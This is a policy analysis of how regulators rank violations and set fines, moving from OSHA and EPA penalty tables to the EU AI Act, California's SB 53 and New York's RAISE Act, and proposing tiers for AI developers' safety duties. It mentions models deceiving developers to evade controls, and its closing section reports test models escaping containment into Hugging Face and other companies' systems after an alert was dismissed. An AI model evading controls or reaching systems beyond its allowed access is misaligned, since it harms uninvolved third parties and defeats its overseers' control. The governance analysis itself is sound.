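Suppose a metal shop with 20 employees runs a press without a guard for four hours every working day. The press could take off a finger, so severity is High and probability is Greater. The starting fine is $16,550.

OSHA then applies its reductions one after another. On 14 July 2025 it made some of them more generous (US Department of Labor, 2025).

| Reduction | Before the change | Since the change |
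|---|---|---|
| History | 10% for employers inspected in the past five years with no serious violations | 20%, and employers that OSHA has never inspected also qualify |
| Good faith | Up to 25% for an effective safety programme | Up to 25% |
| Size | 70% for up to 10 employees, 60% for 11 to 25 | 70% for up to 25 employees |

Larger employers get a 30% penalty reduction with up to 100 employees, 10% with up to 250, and none above that. An employer's history can also raise its penalty. *Updated OSHA Penalties and Debt Collection Procedures* (2025), a summary by the trade association TRSA, lists a 20% increase as well as the 20% reduction.

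A violation with High severity and Greater probability qualifies only for the history and size reductions. If OSHA has never inspected the metal shop, the history reduction lowers the fine to $13,240, and the size reduction then lowers it to $3,972. That is 40% less than the $6,620 fine under the old rules. A company with 300 employees and the same record would be fined $13,240 for the same press.

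Suppose the shop has a second unguarded press, which a trained worker uses for an hour twice a year. Severity is still High but probability is Lesser, so the fine starts at $11,823 and all the reductions are available. One is a 15% "quick fix" credit. The law firm Littler says the employer must correct the hazard within five days to get it, or within 15 days if the employer explains the delay. With a written safety programme and a prompt repair, the shop would pay $1,809.

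The Labor Department defended the changes, saying that small employers acting in good faith should not face the same penalties as large ones with "abundant resources". The Economic Policy Institute's *OSHA weakens workplace safety penalties for smaller businesses* criticizes them. The economics of fines mostly supports the critics. A lost finger does the same harm at a small shop as at a large one, and the guard that would prevent it probably costs about as much. A small shop may expose fewer workers, but the inspector has already accounted for that when rating probability.

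The daily penalties give the shop a strong reason to fit a guard once OSHA has cited it, but much less reason to fit one earlier. If OSHA inspects one such shop in twenty each year, the expected fine for leaving the press unguarded is about $200 a year.

The new history reduction is also hard to justify. A clean inspection is some evidence that an employer follows the rules, but never having been inspected is not. OSHA does let its local directors withhold reductions. In one of the manual's examples, a director responds to an amputation by refusing the size reduction for every machine-guarding violation that could cause another. The metal shop would then pay $13,240.

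### When the smaller risk gets the larger fine

Combining severity with probability ranks the two presses more accurately than severity alone. Either press could take off a finger, so severity alone would rank them equally, even though workers use one for about 1,000 hours a year and the other for two hours. OSHA's table ranks them in the right order, but the starting fine for the heavily used press is only 40% higher, for 500 times the exposure.

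Comparing hazards of different severity is harder. The following figures are invented, and the grades assume that a 1% chance counts as Lesser.

| Hazard | Chance of injury in a year | Cost of the injury | Expected harm | Grade | Starting fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut hand at a conveyor | 40% | $5,000 | $2,000 | Low, Greater | $11,823 |
| Broken leg at a loading dock | 30% | $50,000 | $15,000 | Medium, Greater | $14,187 |
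| Death from faulty wiring | 1% | $10 million | $100,000 | High, Lesser | $11,823 |

The wiring causes by far the most expected harm, but its fine is lower than the loading dock's and no higher than the conveyor's. Ranking by severity alone would have put all three in the right order. The duties in the first section give a similar result. If a 1% chance of harm now counts as Greater, the routine filing (Duty A) has Low severity and Greater probability, while the supporting check (Duty C) has High severity and Lesser probability. The table gives them the same fine, although violating Duty C causes 500 times as much expected harm.

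Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that tables combining a few grades of likelihood with a few grades of severity can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. They are least reliable when the more likely harms tend to be milder, and can then do worse than ranking at random. This is the case in many workplaces, where cuts and bruises are common and deaths are rare.

The error in OSHA's table comes from the size of its steps. Moving from Lesser to Greater probability adds $4,727 to the fine, the same as moving up two grades of severity. But in the example, a death is two grades above a cut hand and 2,000 times as harmful, while the conveyor's injury is only 40 times as likely as the death. Numbering the grades does not help if the numbers are evenly spaced. The Washington State Legislature has the state's inspectors score severity from 1 to 3, so a death counts as three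 times as bad as a temporary injury.

Levine (2012), in *Improving Risk Matrices*, argued for logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the likelihood or the harm by the same factor. Suppose that factor is ten. A likelihood of 1% to 10% scores 1, and a higher likelihood scores 2. Harm of at least $1,000 scores 1, at least $10,000 scores 2, and so on up to 5 for $10 million or more. Adding the two scores gives 3 for the conveyor, 4 for the loading dock and 6 for the wiring, which is the right order. Two hazards whose totals differ by one can still be ranked in the wrong order, but only if their expected harms are within a factor of ten.

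Such a scale needs numbers, but OSHA defines its grades only as "relatively high" and "relatively low" likelihood. That vagueness partly protects the table from Cox's criticism. An inspector could reasonably call a 1% yearly chance of death relatively high, which would give the wiring the top fine. A local director can also propose the top amount for a moderate hazard if deterrence requires it. Both corrections depend on someone noticing that the table's result is wrong.

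Ranking by severity alone can fail just as badly. Suppose one drum holds a very toxic waste that would do $50 million of damage if it leaked, but the drum is sound and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking. Another holds a milder solvent that would do $1 million of damage, but the drum is rusting and has a 50% chance of leaking. Ranking by severity puts the first drum higher, even though its expected harm is $5,000 and the second drum's is $500,000. Severity alone works well when hazards differ mainly in how much harm they could do, but these drums differ far more in their chance of leaking.

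### The hazardous-waste table

Under the *Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) Civil Penalty Policy* (2003), staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grade each violation by its potential for harm and by the extent of deviation from the requirement. The table below gives the penalty amounts in the policy as issued by Suarez (2003), then a senior EPA official.

| Potential for harm | Major deviation | Moderate deviation | Minor deviation |
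|---|---|---|---|
| Major | $22,000–$27,500 | $16,500–$21,999 | $12,100–$16,499 |
| Moderate | $8,800–$12,099 | $5,500–$8,799 | $3,300–$5,499 |
| Minor | $1,650–$3,299 | $550–$1,649 | $110–$549 |

EPA has since raised the amounts for inflation. The 2024 adjustments are the latest in effect for its penalty policies, according to the agency's *Enforcement Policy, Guidance & Publications*. The calculations here use the 2003 figures.

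Likelihood and severity both belong to potential for harm, so they share one side of the table. Staff first consider the "probability of exposure", which mostly concerns whether the violation could lead to a release. Rusting drums, missing monitoring equipment and contamination already in the soil all raise it. Staff then consider how serious a release would be, based on the amount and toxicity of the waste, the people and wildlife nearby, and the chance that air or groundwater would carry the waste to them. EPA's "probability" therefore covers only the first part of h, and the rest is combined with H, the consequence severity.

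The policy has no formula for combining these factors. Potential for harm is Major if the risk of exposure is "substantial", Moderate if it is "significant" and Minor if it is "relatively low". An official can therefore grade the rusting drum as the greater danger, which avoids the errors built into OSHA's table. But two officials could easily disagree about whether a risk is substantial or only significant. Like the NRC, EPA grades violations by the harm they could have caused, because violators rarely control whether their pollution harms anyone.

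In EPA's table, the lowest fine in each row is higher than the highest fine in the row below. A small shortfall with Major potential for harm therefore always starts with a higher fine than a complete failure with Moderate potential. NERC's ranges overlap, so they don't guarantee this order. EPA's fines also vary far more than OSHA's, with the highest 250 times the lowest.

The degree of breach can affect the ratings for both potential for harm and deviation from the requirement. In one of EPA's examples, a site must inspect its containers every week but does so only twice a month. EPA rates the potential for harm as Moderate because some inspections took place and a leak could go unnoticed for at most about two weeks. If the deviation is also Moderate, the fine is $5,500 to $8,799. A site that never inspected would probably be rated Major for both and owe $22,000 to $27,500.

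The penalty for missing half the inspections is therefore about 30% of the penalty for missing them all. This is reasonable here because a leak found within two weeks does much less damage than one that nobody finds. Where each missed task does equal harm, the same grades would set the penalties for partial failures too low.

### Serious violations without a spill

Potential for harm has a second part, which EPA calls harm to the regulatory programme. A violation is Major if it either creates a substantial risk of exposure or has a substantial adverse effect on how the programme works. EPA's examples of programme harm include operating without a permit, ignoring a formal request for information, and failing to notify the agency that a site handles hazardous waste.

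Suppose a workshop keeps waste solvent in sound drums but has never notified EPA, which is a Major deviation. The risk of exposure is low, so on that basis alone the potential for harm would be Minor, and the midpoint of the penalty range would be about $2,475. But EPA cannot oversee a site it does not know about. If staff rate the potential for harm as Major for that reason, the midpoint is $24,750, ten times as much.

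EPA can add a smaller amount for each further day of violation, usually 5% to 20% of the fine in the table. It also adds any significant amount the violator saved by breaking the rule.

| Part of the penalty | Amount |
|---|---|
| First day | $24,750 |
| 30 further days at 10% | $74,250 |
| Invented savings from not complying | $15,000 |
| Total before adjustments | $114,000 |

Staff can then raise or lower the part of the penalty that isn't based on savings to account for good faith, negligence and past violations. In a settlement, they can also reduce it if the violator cannot pay.

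A fine this large for a missing notice makes sense given p, the chance of detection. Suppose the workshop's other violations deserve $20,000 in fines, and EPA catches half of such violations at sites it knows about but only 2% at sites it doesn't. By staying hidden, the workshop cuts its expected fines from $10,000 to $400. To cancel that $9,600 advantage with a 2% chance of detection, the fine for hiding would have to be $480,000. The $114,000 penalty falls well short, but at the highest daily rate a violation lasting 180 days could bring a fine of just over $1 million. The NRC has a similar reason to punish false statements that impede its work.

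Programme harm could stretch to cover almost any paperwork. Suarez's policy calls all regulatory requirements "fundamental to the continued integrity of the RCRA program", which by itself would justify a heavy fine for any late form. But under the policy, typing a name on a shipping record that requires a signature may have only Minor potential for harm if the record is otherwise reliable. Using the wrong wording in a trust agreement is Major if the change would leave no money to close the site safely. In both examples, the grade depends on whether the document still serves its purpose.

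EPA later applied similar reasoning to missing permits. A factory that produces hazardous waste can store it without a permit if it meets certain conditions, such as training its staff. If it fails one condition, it may count in law as an unpermitted storage facility, the same violation as a site that ignored the rules entirely. Under an amendment to the policy, staff should assign a lower potential for harm if the factory met most of the conditions. They should also avoid counting the same facts twice when they penalise both the missing permit and the failure behind it.

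EPA can make this distinction because it grades each violation after finding it, and its policy warns staff against classifying violations automatically. A regulator that fixes its tiers in advance would have to write two duties, one for sites that never sought a permit or an exemption and another for those that narrowly missed the conditions.

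## How the EU and US state AI laws rank obligations

A regulator that wants to rank duties in advance has to write them narrowly enough to rank. Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York mostly avoided this. The EU's AI Act instead ranks uses of AI and then models, while the two states' laws single out the largest developers. Once one of these laws applies to a developer, nearly all the developer's duties rank equally, so whoever sets the fine has to decide which violations matter most.

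### Uses of AI

The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. This differs from h × H, the expected harm from one violation, because the Act's probability is the chance that an AI system harms someone at all, including when everybody follows the rules. The Act's definition can therefore be used to compare how dangerous different uses are, but not to determine which duty is worst to break.

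The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into tiers by how they are used. It bans some uses outright. It classes others as high-risk, such as marking students' work or acting as a safety component in the supply of electricity, and imposes many duties on them. A few more uses carry only a duty of disclosure. For example, a chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. The same language model can therefore be high-risk when a university uses it to grade exams and carry almost no duties when a café uses it to write a menu.

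The EU AI Act does not rank the duties within its high-risk tier. The provider of an exam-marking system must look for bias that could lead to discrimination and attach a CE marking, the label that shows a product meets EU rules. Omitting the label might harm nobody, but thousands of students could lose a university place if the provider misses bias.

Article 99 ranks violations by capping fines at 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for banned uses, 3% for most other violations and 1% for misleading the authorities. The 7% cap follows the ranking of uses, but the missed bias and the missing label share the 3% cap, at least for systems that the EU's AI Office supervises directly. For those systems, which include most whose provider also built the underlying model, the amended Act applies the 3% cap to infringement of "any applicable provision".

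The high-risk duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as education, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the delay among eight changes that companies should prioritise, along with a larger enforcement role for the AI Office. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law, says that late technical standards and late national arrangements made compliance harder than expected.

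The order in which duties take effect is a poor guide to their importance. The bans on the most harmful uses came first, in February 2025, but the later delay to the high-risk duties had nothing to do with how dangerous those uses are.

### Models and the computing power behind them

The EU AI Act treats general-purpose models separately because nobody can say in advance what people will use them for. Every developer of such a model has some basic duties, with additional duties if the model poses "systemic risk".

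artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* includes the definition of that term. A systemic risk comes from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread "at scale across the value chain". It resembles the grid's definition of a cascade in that the danger lies partly in how far the harm can spread. It also has the same gap, because it contains no number of deaths, euros or people affected.

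In practice, the first test is computing power. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. The threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

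Computing power is easy to measure, and a developer knows it before anyone else does, but it measures neither h nor H. Two models trained with the same amount of computing can differ a great deal in how much they would help someone build a weapon and in how well their developers have secured them. Like registration on the grid, the threshold also treats a model just above it the same as one far above it.

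### One ceiling for every model duty

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a single ceiling on fines for developers of general-purpose models, at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks any relevant provision. It may also fine a developer that ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer, fails to carry out a measure the Commission has asked for, or refuses access to a model for evaluation.

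The table lists some of the duties under that ceiling. The right-hand column is a judgement about plausible results and does not come from the Act.

| Duty | Which models | What could follow from a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation up to date | All general-purpose models, with an exception for some open ones | Officials work from old information |
| Publish a summary of the training content | All general-purpose models | Authors cannot tell whether the developer used their work |
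| Notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the systemic-risk test | Systemic risk | The Commission does not know it should be supervising the model |
| Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | Systemic risk | A dangerous capability goes unnoticed |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Systemic risk | A known danger stays in place |
| Report serious incidents without undue delay | Systemic risk | Other developers repeat the failure |
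| Protect the model and its hardware from attackers | Systemic risk | A thief gets the model and can remove its safeguards |

A developer that publishes its training summary a month late faces the same maximum fine as one that fails to protect its model from theft. The actual fines can differ, because the next part of the article requires the Commission to consider the "nature, gravity and duration" of the infringement when setting the amount. The Commission must also keep the fine proportionate and appropriate, and take into account commitments the developer has made, including under a code of practice.

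These factors could largely serve the purpose of a tier. "Nature" could cover which duty the developer broke, and "gravity" could cover the expected harm. But "gravity" could equally mean the extent of the breach, in which case publishing no summary at all would be graver than leaving a small security gap. The article does not weight the factors or mention the likelihood of harm.

Treating duration as a separate factor can mislead the Commission. Suppose, with invented figures, that a missing summary causes $1,000 of expected harm a day for 300 days, while a security lapse causes $5 million of expected harm a day for three days. The lapse causes fifty times as much expected harm ($15 million against $300,000), even though the summary is missing for a hundred times as long. The US nuclear regulator avoids this error by multiplying the duration by the added risk, and the Commission could do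 the same without a change to the law.

Fines also require intent or negligence, so a developer that tested its model carefully and still missed a dangerous capability may owe nothing, however large the harm. This requirement is defensible, since a fine cannot make a careful developer discover what nobody knew how to look for. But it makes the fine depend on the developer's conduct as well as on the harm the violation could have caused.

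The single ceiling also covers misleading answers, and it may be too low to deter them. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in turnover, whose maximum fine is $600 million, has security bad enough to deserve the full amount. If the Commission has a 50% chance of finding out, the expected fine is $300 million. If a false answer cuts that chance to 10%, the expected fine falls to $60 million. Even if the Commission could add a second $600 million for the false answer, the expected total would be $120 million, which is still less than the $300 million the developer would expect to pay if it answered truthfully.

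The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine their developers began on 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has so far had little time to issue decisions that would show how it interprets "gravity". The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine the Commission imposes, so the judges may partly decide how the obligations rank.

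### Tiers that developers write themselves

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Developers that sign up to the chapter define risk tiers for each model, based largely on what it can do, and include at least one tier it has not yet reached. They decide in advance which safeguards each tier needs.

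A developer's lowest tier for biological weapons might cover models that only repeat textbooks, and its next tier might cover models that can guide a beginner through difficult laboratory steps. A model that moves up a tier needs stronger safeguards before release. These tiers resemble the grid's categories for computer systems. They rank models by danger but don't establish whether skipping a test is worse than skipping a report.

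California's law allows the same approach. It requires large developers to write and publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains, among other things, how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The thresholds they use for this "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

Developers have a stake in where they set their thresholds. The grid's companies also voted on their own tiers, but FERC then reviewed the results. SB 53 does not require anyone to approve a developer's framework. Its main check is that outsiders can read the framework and object that a threshold is too high. A developer that wants few obligations could write a framework that commits it to very little.

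### Harm in California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed.

The law covers frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Only large frontier developers, whose revenue together with their affiliates' exceeded $500 million in the previous year, have to write a framework.

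Unlike the EU, California puts numbers on the harm. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
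- escape the control of its developer or user.

This is a cause-or-contribute test with a minimum size, like the megawatt threshold that MidAmerican suggested for cascades. Everyone can tell whether 50 people died, but "foreseeable and material" has no numeric threshold, so two officials can still disagree about h as much as FERC and NERC did.

The words "single incident" also leave a gap. If a model helps 100 unconnected criminals carry out attacks that each do $20 million of damage, the total is $2 billion, but no single attack comes near the threshold. Lawyers could argue that a shared cause makes the attacks one incident. Grid regulators faced the same problem with coordinated attacks on small power plants.

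Developers must report the "critical safety incidents" on a second list in the law. These include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

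Only the last of these covers a near miss. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody has yet been hurt, the theft is not a critical safety incident, even though the thieves could misuse the model later. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late changes to the bill narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Under the nuclear regulator's approach, the theft would be judged by what it could have led to, as the corroded lid at Davis-Besse was.

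SB 53 comes closest to ranking obligations by danger in its deadlines. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework. The length of a deadline does not affect the size of the penalty for missing it.

### "The severity of the violation"

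Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists four failures: not publishing or sending a required document, making a false or misleading statement, not reporting an incident, and not following one's own framework. All four carry a civil penalty that depends on "the severity of the violation" and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill set the ceiling at $10 million, according to the Assembly's analysis.

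The law does not define severity. On the grid, the word means the degree of breach, but in workplace inspections it means the possible injury. Suppose one developer publishes nothing about a harmless model, and another skips one of twenty promised tests on a dangerous model, and that test would have revealed that the model could help build a weapon. The first violation is more severe under the grid's meaning, and the second is more severe under the workplace meaning. The workplace meaning fits the law's purpose better, since the legislature wrote the law to deal with catastrophic risk, but the Attorney General and the courts have to choose which meaning applies.

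The clause applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must still report critical safety incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the clause sets no penalty for breaking either rule. California therefore ranks developers by revenue, which protects small companies from heavy costs and is a reasonable guide to who can pay. Revenue is a weaker guide to danger, because a company with $400 million in revenue can train the same model as one with $20 billion.

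The final, amended version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law. The main difference for ranking is the penalty, which is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Like California's clause, this does not rank duties, because the higher maximum depends on the developer's record. A second late document can therefore carry a larger maximum penalty than a first failure to report a disaster.

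### The ceilings side by side

The next table applies each ceiling to an invented developer with $20 billion in annual turnover.

| Law and violation | Maximum | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, banned use | $1.4 billion | 7% |
| AI Act, most other duties on AI systems | $600 million | 3% |
| AI Act, misleading the authorities about an AI system | $200 million | 1% |
| AI Act, any duty on a general-purpose model | $600 million | 3% |
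| SB 53, any violation | $1 million | 0.005% |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.005% |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 0.015% |

If the same developer fails to protect its model, the maximum penalty in the EU is 600 times the maximum in California. California's maximum is $1 million, which the developer earns in less than half an hour.

The gap affects the ranking of the fines as well as their total. The first section's fines of $20,000 for the routine filing, $10 million for the supporting check and $200 million for the critical protection all fit under the EU's ceiling, so the Commission can keep them in order. California's ceiling reduces the last two to $1 million each.

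A maximum fine based on turnover reflects a company's ability to pay, which has little to do with the harm. If a developer with $2 billion in turnover left an equally dangerous model unprotected, its maximum would be $60 million instead of $600 million. The €15 million alternative applies to developers with less than €500 million in turnover, so one with €100 million could in theory be fined 15% of its turnover. The Commission does not have to impose a fine near the maximum, and proportionality should stop it from doing so for a late summary.

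In addition to any fine, a developer that a state sues for hiding a dangerous incident would probably lose customers and staff, and those losses might exceed any penalty under these laws. But bad publicity is hard to control, and a company that isn't caught avoids it.

### What counts as one violation

California's penalty ceiling applies to each violation, so the total depends on how the Attorney General and the courts count violations, which SB 53 does not specify. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to run ten safety tests before each release, then releases four models without running any. The failure is discovered after 90 days.

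| What counts as a violation | Number | Maximum in California |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to follow the framework | 1 | $1 million |
| Each model released | 4 | $4 million |
| Each missed test | 40 | $40 million |
| Each missed test on each day | 3,600 | $3.6 billion |

The last reading is the hardest to defend because US law on the grid and on nuclear plants sets maximum fines per violation per day, and California's clause has no such wording. Without that reading, even the strictest count stays far below the EU's $600 million.

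If each missed test counts as a violation, a developer that promises ten specific tests can commit ten violations per model, while one that promises only to "test thoroughly" can commit one. This gives developers a reason to make less precise promises. Counting each release instead avoids this problem and fits the danger better, because the harm comes from putting an untested model into use. But a developer that has skipped one test then has no reason to run the other nine, unless the court treats skipping one as less severe than skipping all ten. The trade associations made the same complaint about FERC's scoring of cyber security.

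In New York, the maximum penalty for each violation also depends on how violations are counted. If every missed test after the first is a later violation, the maximum for the 40 tests is $118 million. If a violation is "later" only when a court has already found an earlier one, the maximum is $40 million.

The EU's text is also somewhat unclear. Article 101 allows "fines not exceeding 3%", which could cap the fine for each infringement or the total fine in one decision. The ambiguity matters less in the EU, because $600 million is enough to penalize several serious failures at once.

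### Leaving the rank to the enforcer

The duties in these laws are few and very broad, which is a good reason not to sort them into fixed tiers. NERC had more than 700 requirements to rank, some as narrow as a yearly password change, whereas Article 55 lists four duties for models with systemic risk. A developer could violate the duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" by ignoring clear signs that a model can design a virus, or by writing up a minor concern badly. Putting that duty in the high tier would not distinguish between the two violations, so a useful ranking would require splitting the duty first.

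Legislatures also have little evidence for ranking AI obligations. FERC could look back at eight blackouts, and the nuclear regulator has a risk model for every reactor, but nobody has comparable records for advanced AI. Any tier a legislature chose in 2026 might be wrong by 2028. An enforcer can instead examine the specific model, the lapse and the safeguards that were still working, as the grid's enforcers do.

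One argument for fixing the rank in advance is that some violations are easier to detect than others. Anyone can see that a developer hasn't published its training summary, so the chance of detection is close to 1. Weak security can't be seen from outside, so the chance might be 0.1. If a developer expects a $50 million fine for either violation, the expected cost is $50 million for the missing summary and $5 million for the weak security, which gives it ten times as much reason to publish the summary as to fix its security. Equal fine ceilings don't cause this imbalance by themselves, but unlike a published rank, they give the developer no sign that the enforcer would treat the two violations differently.

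An enforcer who ranks violations one at a time also does so under pressure. The first big case will probably follow an incident that made the news, and its penalty will become the reference point for later cases whether or not the violation was typical. If a violation caused no harm, hindsight makes it seem less serious. California's Attorney General is an elected politician, and the European Commission has to deal with foreign governments that care about their own companies. If the ranking is written down beforehand, both can cite it when they are pressed to be harsher or more lenient.

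Enforcers could rank these duties without a new law. The US hazardous-waste table is a policy the agency wrote for its own staff, and the statute behind it has no such grid. The Commission could publish a similar document on what "gravity" means for each duty in Articles 53 and 55, and the Attorney General could do so for the four failures in SB 53, although it would not bind a California court. Even a rough order would help, such as one that put security, testing and honest answers above summaries and contact details and left the exact penalties to each case. Enforcers could revise the order as they learn more, which is much harder for a legislature.

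## Assigning tiers to safety obligations for advanced AI

Nobody seems to have published a list that assigns each of an AI developer's safety duties a tier in advance, as NERC does for the grid. Researchers have instead proposed graded penalties, ranked the precautions developers could take, and argued for limits on the risk a model may pose.

### What researchers have proposed

*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) comes closest to assigning tiers to safety obligations, with a scale of penalties for three groups of violations. A late safety report is a minor violation and brings a fine that grows with each repetition. Releasing a model without the required outside testing is more serious and could lead to a larger fine or a suspension of some of the developer's work. The severe group includes hiding risks, falsifying test results and defying an order to pause.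 For these, a developer could lose its licence to release models and a share of its worldwide revenue, and in extreme cases face criminal prosecution.

The order is sensible, but the scale mixes quantities that the grid's regulators keep separate. Ayobami treats skipping the outside tests as especially serious if people later use the model for election deepfakes, which makes the penalty depend on harm that happened to follow. The severe group also depends partly on intent, so a developer that openly skipped the tests on a model of unknown danger could rank below one that lied about a small risk. The suspensions are the most useful part of the proposal, because they can deter a developer that would hardly notice the fine.

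Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, ranked precautions instead of violations. They asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons and other threats to public health, and discrimination. The experts had to assume that the law required each measure and a competent regulator oversaw it. The table shows the lowest and highest agreement across the four risks for some of the most popular measures.

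| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would reduce the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing a model's risks before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audits before release | 62–87% |
| Outside review of how the developer tests | 63–83% |
| Filtering what users ask and what the model answers | 51–84% |
| Third-party limits on intolerable risk | 51–78% |

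Neglecting a measure that prevents a lot of harm should cause a lot of harm, so these ratings are some evidence about h × H, the expected harm from one violation. But the percentages show how many experts think a measure helps, not how much they think it helps. A measure that everyone expects to help slightly would rank above one that 60% of experts consider essential. Protecting models from theft got mixed ratings, perhaps because theft has little to do with discrimination. Only a quarter of the invited experts answered, and 8% of those came from industry, so the sample also leaned towards academics and non-profits.

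Other proposals rank models or incidents. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would set explicit limits on risk and make developers demonstrate that their models are safe, a burden similar to the one FERC put on NERC in the tree-clearance dispute. Such limits help decide whether a developer may release a model, but they don't determine which duty is worst to break. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests reporting deadlines that range from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. Officials can apply this ranking only after something has gone wrong.

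### A first pass through eight duties

The assignment below is illustrative, and no regulator has adopted it. It covers eight duties: securing a model's weights, testing for dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards before release, isolating test environments, reporting incidents, giving outside evaluators access, publishing a safety framework, and keeping records. Like the planning clause in NERC's definitions, it assumes that the dangerous conditions exist, in this case a model able to contribute to a catastrophe of the size specified in California's law.

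The first step is to assume that the developer has broken the duty completely. The tier then does not depend on the likelihood of violation, v, and a separate scale for the degree of breach covers small shortfalls.

The second step is to identify how the violation could lead to the catastrophe. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a suitable tool, the bow-tie diagram, which shows causes on the left, a critical event in the middle, consequences on the right, and the safety barriers between them. For stolen weights, the cause might be an intruder with an employee's login, the critical event might be the copying of the weights, and the consequence might be an attack planned with the model's help. Access limits and alarms are barriers before the theft, but there are almost none after it, because a developer cannot recall a copy or stop a thief from removing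 the model's safeguards.

Mapping every way that a breach of each duty could lead to harm would take a long time. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that its method, which traces each way of losing control back to particular hazards and losses, can be applied selectively. An official could start with the few hazards that could do the most damage.

The third step is to ask whether the violation causes the harm, contributes to it, or removes a chance to stop it. Nearly every violation contributes to some harm, so assigning a tier requires a narrower test, and this section uses the one suggested for planning duties on the grid. A duty is High if breaking it makes catastrophe possible or disables the safeguards that would catch the problem. It is Medium if breaking it removes one chance to stop the harm but leaves others, and Lower in all other cases.

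Securing weights is High for the reason the diagram shows. Applying safeguards before release is High because, without them, a user can ask the model for help with a weapon. Testing is High because a developer that doesn't know what its model can do has no reason to add safeguards or extra security, so one violation leaves several protections missing.

Giving evaluators access ranks as Medium because the developer's own tests remain if access is denied. Isolating test environments also ranks as Medium, at least on a first pass, because a leaky environment causes harm only if a model also leaves it, can do damage outside, and goes unnoticed. Incident reports, frameworks and records look like paperwork, so an official in a hurry would put all three in the Lower tier.

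### Separating the action from the paperwork

The fourth step is to split duties that combine an action with its documentation. FERC kept such duties whole, but an AI regulator with few duties can split them.

Incident reporting involves two obligations. The first is to warn people who can still limit the harm. If thieves have a dangerous model and the developer says nothing, nobody else knows to prepare for an attack, so this obligation belongs in the High tier. The second is to send a full account afterwards, which helps other developers avoid the same failure. Medium is enough for this one because the incident is over by then.

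The duty to warn also needs a suitable trigger. Many countries send AI incidents through reporting channels built for other purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that an incident may then trigger no duty, however severe, if it involves no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction. Loss of control over a model or its weights would be a better trigger, and would cover thefts that have not yet hurt anyone.

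*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that better documentation of how developers manage risk can make development both safer and cheaper. This is plausible for transcripts of tests and of AI agents' actions, because without them nobody can work out how a failure began. Keeping transcripts is therefore a Medium obligation, while keeping them in the required format is Lower.

### What the 2026 Hugging Face incident adds

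The fifth step is to check the draft against real events. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for cyberattack skills got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They reached parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that they got into a Modal Labs customer's environment and a user's account at another service.

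The isolation duty failed here, and some of the effects fell on companies that had no part in the test. Axios reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. Stopping it might not have prevented the July intrusion. But monitoring offers protection only if someone is required to act on the alerts, so the isolation duty should include stopping a test when containment is in doubt.

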